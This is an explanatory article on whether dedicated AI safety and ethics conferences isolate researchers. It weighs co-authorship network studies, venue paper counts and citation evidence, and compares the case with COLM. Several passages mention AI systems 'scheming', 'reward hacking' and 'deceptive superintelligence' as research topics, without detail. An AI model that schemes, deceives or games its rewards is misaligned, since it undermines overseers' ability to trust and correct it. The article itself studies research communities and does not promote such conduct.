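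### The argument about insularity

The critics in 2021 mostly compared a safety journal with NeurIPS or AAAI, but many safety researchers don't submit their work to any conference. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how they built their own system of training programmes, nonprofits, funders and online forums, partly because universities had long dismissed their concerns.

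Speed was another reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said that people had usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter.

In 2023, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, described the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not writing machine learning papers. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. The first reason fairly describes the isolation that worries critics of separate venues.

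The article gives several examples of the harm this does. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent methods that NLP conferences published years ago. Other researchers compared work on "scheming" AI systems with the ape language studies of the 1970s, and argued that a small circle of authors who all expect powerful AI soon may read too much into a model's behaviour. Funding also comes from a small group. Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI.

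Some alignment researchers defend posting their work on blogs and forums rather than publishing it at conferences. One replied to Krueger that getting papers into conferences would halve the research some people did, and that a clear blog post could reach the same readers. This researcher had got to know many neuroscientists by emailing them about their papers. A critic answered that few people are so energetic, and that reviewers would quickly find that much of the forums' work duplicates research its authors have never heard of.

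The effect of a new venue depends on where its papers would have gone otherwise. A paper that would have appeared at ICML will probably have fewer readers from outside its field at a dedicated venue, but even a small journal could bring more outside readers to work that would have been a forum post.

### How small the separate venues are

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure the separation. Its dataset contains 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences: the big three, AAAI, five NLP venues, FAccT, AIES and SaTML.

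Their table of papers also shows how small the dedicated venues are. Leaving out NLP, it has 49,725 papers, of which 890 are from FAccT, 583 from AIES and 130 from SaTML:

(890 + 583 + 130) / 49,725 = 1,603 / 49,725 ≈ 3.2%.

The share would have been lower with the 2025 volumes of NeurIPS and ICML, which weren't available yet. The AIES figure also looks too low to include that year's 238 papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) includes all these volumes but leaves out SaTML. In its count, FAccT and AIES published 1,602 of 54,579 papers, or 2.9%.

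The dedicated venues matter much more within their own subjects. Of the 6,442 papers on safety or ethics that Roytburg and Miller kept, 1,461 (23%) came from FAccT, AIES and SaTML. A researcher who reads only the large conferences would miss those papers but could still read the other 77%.

### How they labelled papers and authors

Roytburg and Miller first searched titles and abstracts for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". In a test on 225 papers, the keywords matched most of the relevant papers but also about half of the irrelevant ones. The researchers therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check whether each paper was mainly about safety or ethics. Two people checked 120 of its decisions and agreed with more than 90% of them.

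They then went back to the keywords to decide which side a paper was on. Each paper's score was

safety keywords / (safety keywords + ethics keywords).

Papers with a score of 1 counted as purely safety (2,874 papers), those with 0 as purely ethics (2,959), and those in between as mixed (609). The safety list includes general words such as "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper could count as mixed just for describing tests of its method.

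Roytburg and Miller scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers. They dropped anyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors. Of these, 1,233 were classed as purely safety, 1,003 as purely ethics, and 2,328 (51%) as mixed.

### Who writes with whom

The best-known result is about homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller measured it as the share of co-author links that join two people in the same group, and found that it was 83.1%. Among links that involved a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics authors was 68.2%.

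These percentages are consistent with each other if the network has two groups and, out of every 1,000 links, about 469 join two safety authors, 362 join two ethics authors and 169 join one of each. The overall figure is higher than the other two because each of the 169 links between groups is counted once in the total but is included in both groups' separate figures. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to group, only about half of the links would have been within a group.

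That is a big difference, but the method produces some of it, because an author's label comes from the same papers that create the links. Two people who have written only two papers, both together, will always have the same label, whatever the papers are about. A joint paper also gives its authors the same keywords, so any link between a safety author and an ethics author must involve at least one person whose papers have keywords from both fields.

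Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the authors' labels at random, and the real network had significantly more homophily than the shuffled versions. But shuffling breaks the connection between people's labels and their papers, so you would expect the same result for any two specialities, such as computer vision and speech recognition. Without figures for another pair of fields, it's hard to say whether 83.1% is unusually high.

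### The people in between

Roytburg and Miller also looked at the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, Ana and Chloe are two steps apart and Ben is on the path between them. The table shows how many of the shortest paths between the groups pass through the authors with the most co-authors.

| Network | Top 1% of authors | Top 5% of authors |
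|---|---|---|
| Real | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Same links, shuffled labels | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Rewired links | 38.3% | 77.0% |

The top 1%, about 46 people, had a 58.0% share, compared with 52.9% when the labels were random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, and only about five percentage points relate to safety and ethics.

The researchers called these connections extremely fragile because the share of the top 1% fell to zero after they removed the 100 best-connected authors. It also fell to zero in both artificial networks, so the fragility isn't specific to the links between safety and ethics.

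The next table shows the share of pairs that were connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

In the real data, 16.9% of pairs from different groups were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. (By coincidence, 16.9% is also the share of links that cross between the groups.) Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. But at five steps, ethics authors were less connected to each other than to safety authors. Many of them probably work in small teams spread over several disciplines, which would make them hard to reach from either group.

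### Why this doesn't show that venues cause the split

Safety and ethics researchers seem to collaborate less than they could. However, Roytburg and Miller didn't test whether FAccT, AIES or SaTML contributed to this, and their data give some reason to doubt it. More than three quarters of the papers came from the large conferences. SaTML, the only dedicated venue closer to safety than to ethics, accounted for only 112. Many of these researchers must have published in the same proceedings without collaborating.

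The sample also starts in 2020, two years after FAccT and AIES began, and the main results combine all the years. If the two groups were already separate in 2017, the split could have led to the separate conferences. Because the network combines all the venues, it doesn't show whether researchers who publish at FAccT have fewer safety co-authors than those who publish similar work at NeurIPS.

The network contains only safety and ethics papers, which is the biggest problem for anyone worried about reach. A fairness researcher might also write optimisation papers with many ICML researchers, and none of those papers would appear. The study measures the distance between two groups of researchers who worry about AI, and leaves out most of the machine learning researchers whom the founders of these venues supposedly left behind.

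The labels also make the split harder to interpret. Silva checked 4,317 of the same papers against a narrower definition of safety, limited to highly capable systems. Only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety met it. Another 31% were about making ordinary models reliable, and 32% were general machine learning. So part of the split may be between ethics researchers and technical researchers who wouldn't say they worked on AI safety.

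A better test would track researchers who published at NeurIPS and then at FAccT for the first time, and compare them with similar researchers who never went to FAccT. If separate venues isolate people, the first group should gradually lose co-authors from the rest of machine learning.

Roytburg and Miller's remedies include another separate venue, IASEAI. They presented their study to IASEAI, which published it in July 2026, and urged it to set up joint tracks and mixed review panels. They evidently think a dedicated conference can bring groups together if it covers both groups' subjects.

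### Where the papers go now

Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. The number classified as safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers. Machine learning and NLP conferences published 97.1% of the safety papers. So the reader who predicted in 2021 that the large conferences would take more safety research was right.

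The share of ethics papers published at the field's own venues, FAccT, AIES and EAAMO (a smaller conference on access and equity), fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25.

The results for particular subjects are less reassuring. Agent foundations, the theory that many people at ILIAD work on, had only 37 papers at these conferences in six years. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers rose slightly over that period, from roughly six a year to roughly eight, while the conferences accepted over a thousand more papers on other safety topics. These counts don't show how many theorists tried to publish there.

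Research on race is the clearest case of separation. Of 254 papers that focused on race, the three ethics venues published 139 and the NLP venues 85. Only 30 came from the big three and AAAI, which published nearly 53,000 papers in total. None of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned Black communities in its abstract, which Silva takes as a sign that the field's idea of catastrophe leaves them out.

Silva's definitions put most work on social bias under ethics, so some of that result follows from the definitions. The count by venue doesn't depend on them in the same way, but authors may have preferred FAccT, or reviewers at the large conferences may not have wanted the papers. If the reviewers didn't want them, this research would have had almost nowhere to go in the field without the separate venues.

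### Reading and citing each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how safety and ethics researchers write about each other's fields. They took 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES. In their view, no peer-reviewed conference was devoted exclusively to safety, so they collected 1,780 safety papers from an earlier dataset, safety labs and individual researchers. They then used a language model to score how much each paper dealt with the other field and whether it combined ideas from both.

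They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged". Of the other 163, 59 tried to bridge the fields and 32 attacked the other side. These numbers make the fields look more hostile to each other than they are. Someone who has found a fairer way to approve loans has no particular reason to discuss deceptive superintelligence, and may be friendly toward people who do. But safety papers often ignored ethics even though their authors had no conference of their own, which suggests that the fields can become isolated without separate venues.

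Citations would be better evidence of whether the dedicated conferences reach mainstream machine learning, but Laufer and colleagues' network can't provide it, and nobody seems to have published a count of how often NeurIPS or ICML papers cite those conferences. Roytburg and Miller deliberately left citations out of their study because they are hard to interpret. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) nevertheless describes the study as an investigation of citation patterns, and uses the supposed result to argue that large conferences should divide alignment into subareas with their own reviewers. That may be a good idea, but the study has no citation data to support it.

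The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from a survey of methods for reducing bias in classifiers, *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 341 publications and looked up their citations on Google Scholar. NeurIPS had published 38 of the 341, ICML 27, AAAI 18, FAccT 13 and AIES 12.

Papers at fairness venues had the highest average citations of any group in 2018, 2019 and 2021. These papers were about technical methods, so you would expect lower averages if machine learning researchers had ignored the venues. But FAccT and AIES had only 25 of the papers, or about five a year. In a year with five papers, one paper with 500 citations would raise the average by 100.

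Among the most cited works in Hort and colleagues' survey, only two appeared outside the AI and data conferences, one of them at AIES. Some of the others came out before FAccT and AIES existed, so they could not have been published there. The survey therefore shows that a technical paper at a separate venue can be widely cited, but it doesn't show that machine learning researchers are the ones citing it.

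### A comparison from outside safety

The Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) shows that a separate conference doesn't have to isolate anyone. When it began in 2024, language model researchers could already publish at NeurIPS, ICML or any of the NLP conferences. Paper Copilot's *COLM 2024 Venue Overview* lists 1,036 submissions and 299 accepted papers. That is about fifteen times as many submissions as FAT* had in its first year. Paper Copilot's *COLM 2025 Venue Overview* lists 418 papers, nearly twice as many as FAccT accepted in its eighth year.

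Like other archival venues, COLM doesn't allow double submission, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. *COLM 2026* (Artzi, 2026) lists a paper deadline of 31 March and a decision date of 8 July. NeurIPS papers were due on 6 May, so anyone who wanted to submit the same paper there that year had to withdraw it from COLM. Many researchers have submitted under those terms since the first meeting, which suggests that a new conference doesn't always need years to become attractive.

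Its audience is still small. *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy?* (2025), a report from CNTR, a research centre at Brown University, says that over a thousand people attended in 2025. That is around 4% of NeurIPS's attendance, and between two and three people per paper, similar to the ratio at FAccT. An attendee from UMass AISec, a university research group, liked the more intimate atmosphere.

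COLM keeps its ties to the large conferences through its reviewers. Each reviewer must have been a main author of at least two peer-reviewed papers at related venues, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Someone whose paper gets into COLM has therefore persuaded the same kind of people who review for NeurIPS. A journal for alignment theorists has to look harder for reviewers with ties to the large conferences.

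COLM's subject also gave it a large advantage. Companies were spending billions on language models, and Microsoft and Amazon took part in the 2025 meeting. Machine learning researchers had good reason to read papers on the subject, whichever conference published them. Safety researchers can use this interest too. In 2025 Nicholas Carlini, who had helped organise the 2020 ICLR workshop on trustworthy machine learning, gave an invited talk at COLM on whether language models were worth their harms and risks. The audience had come to hear about language models, so he could reach many people who would not have travelled to a safety conference.
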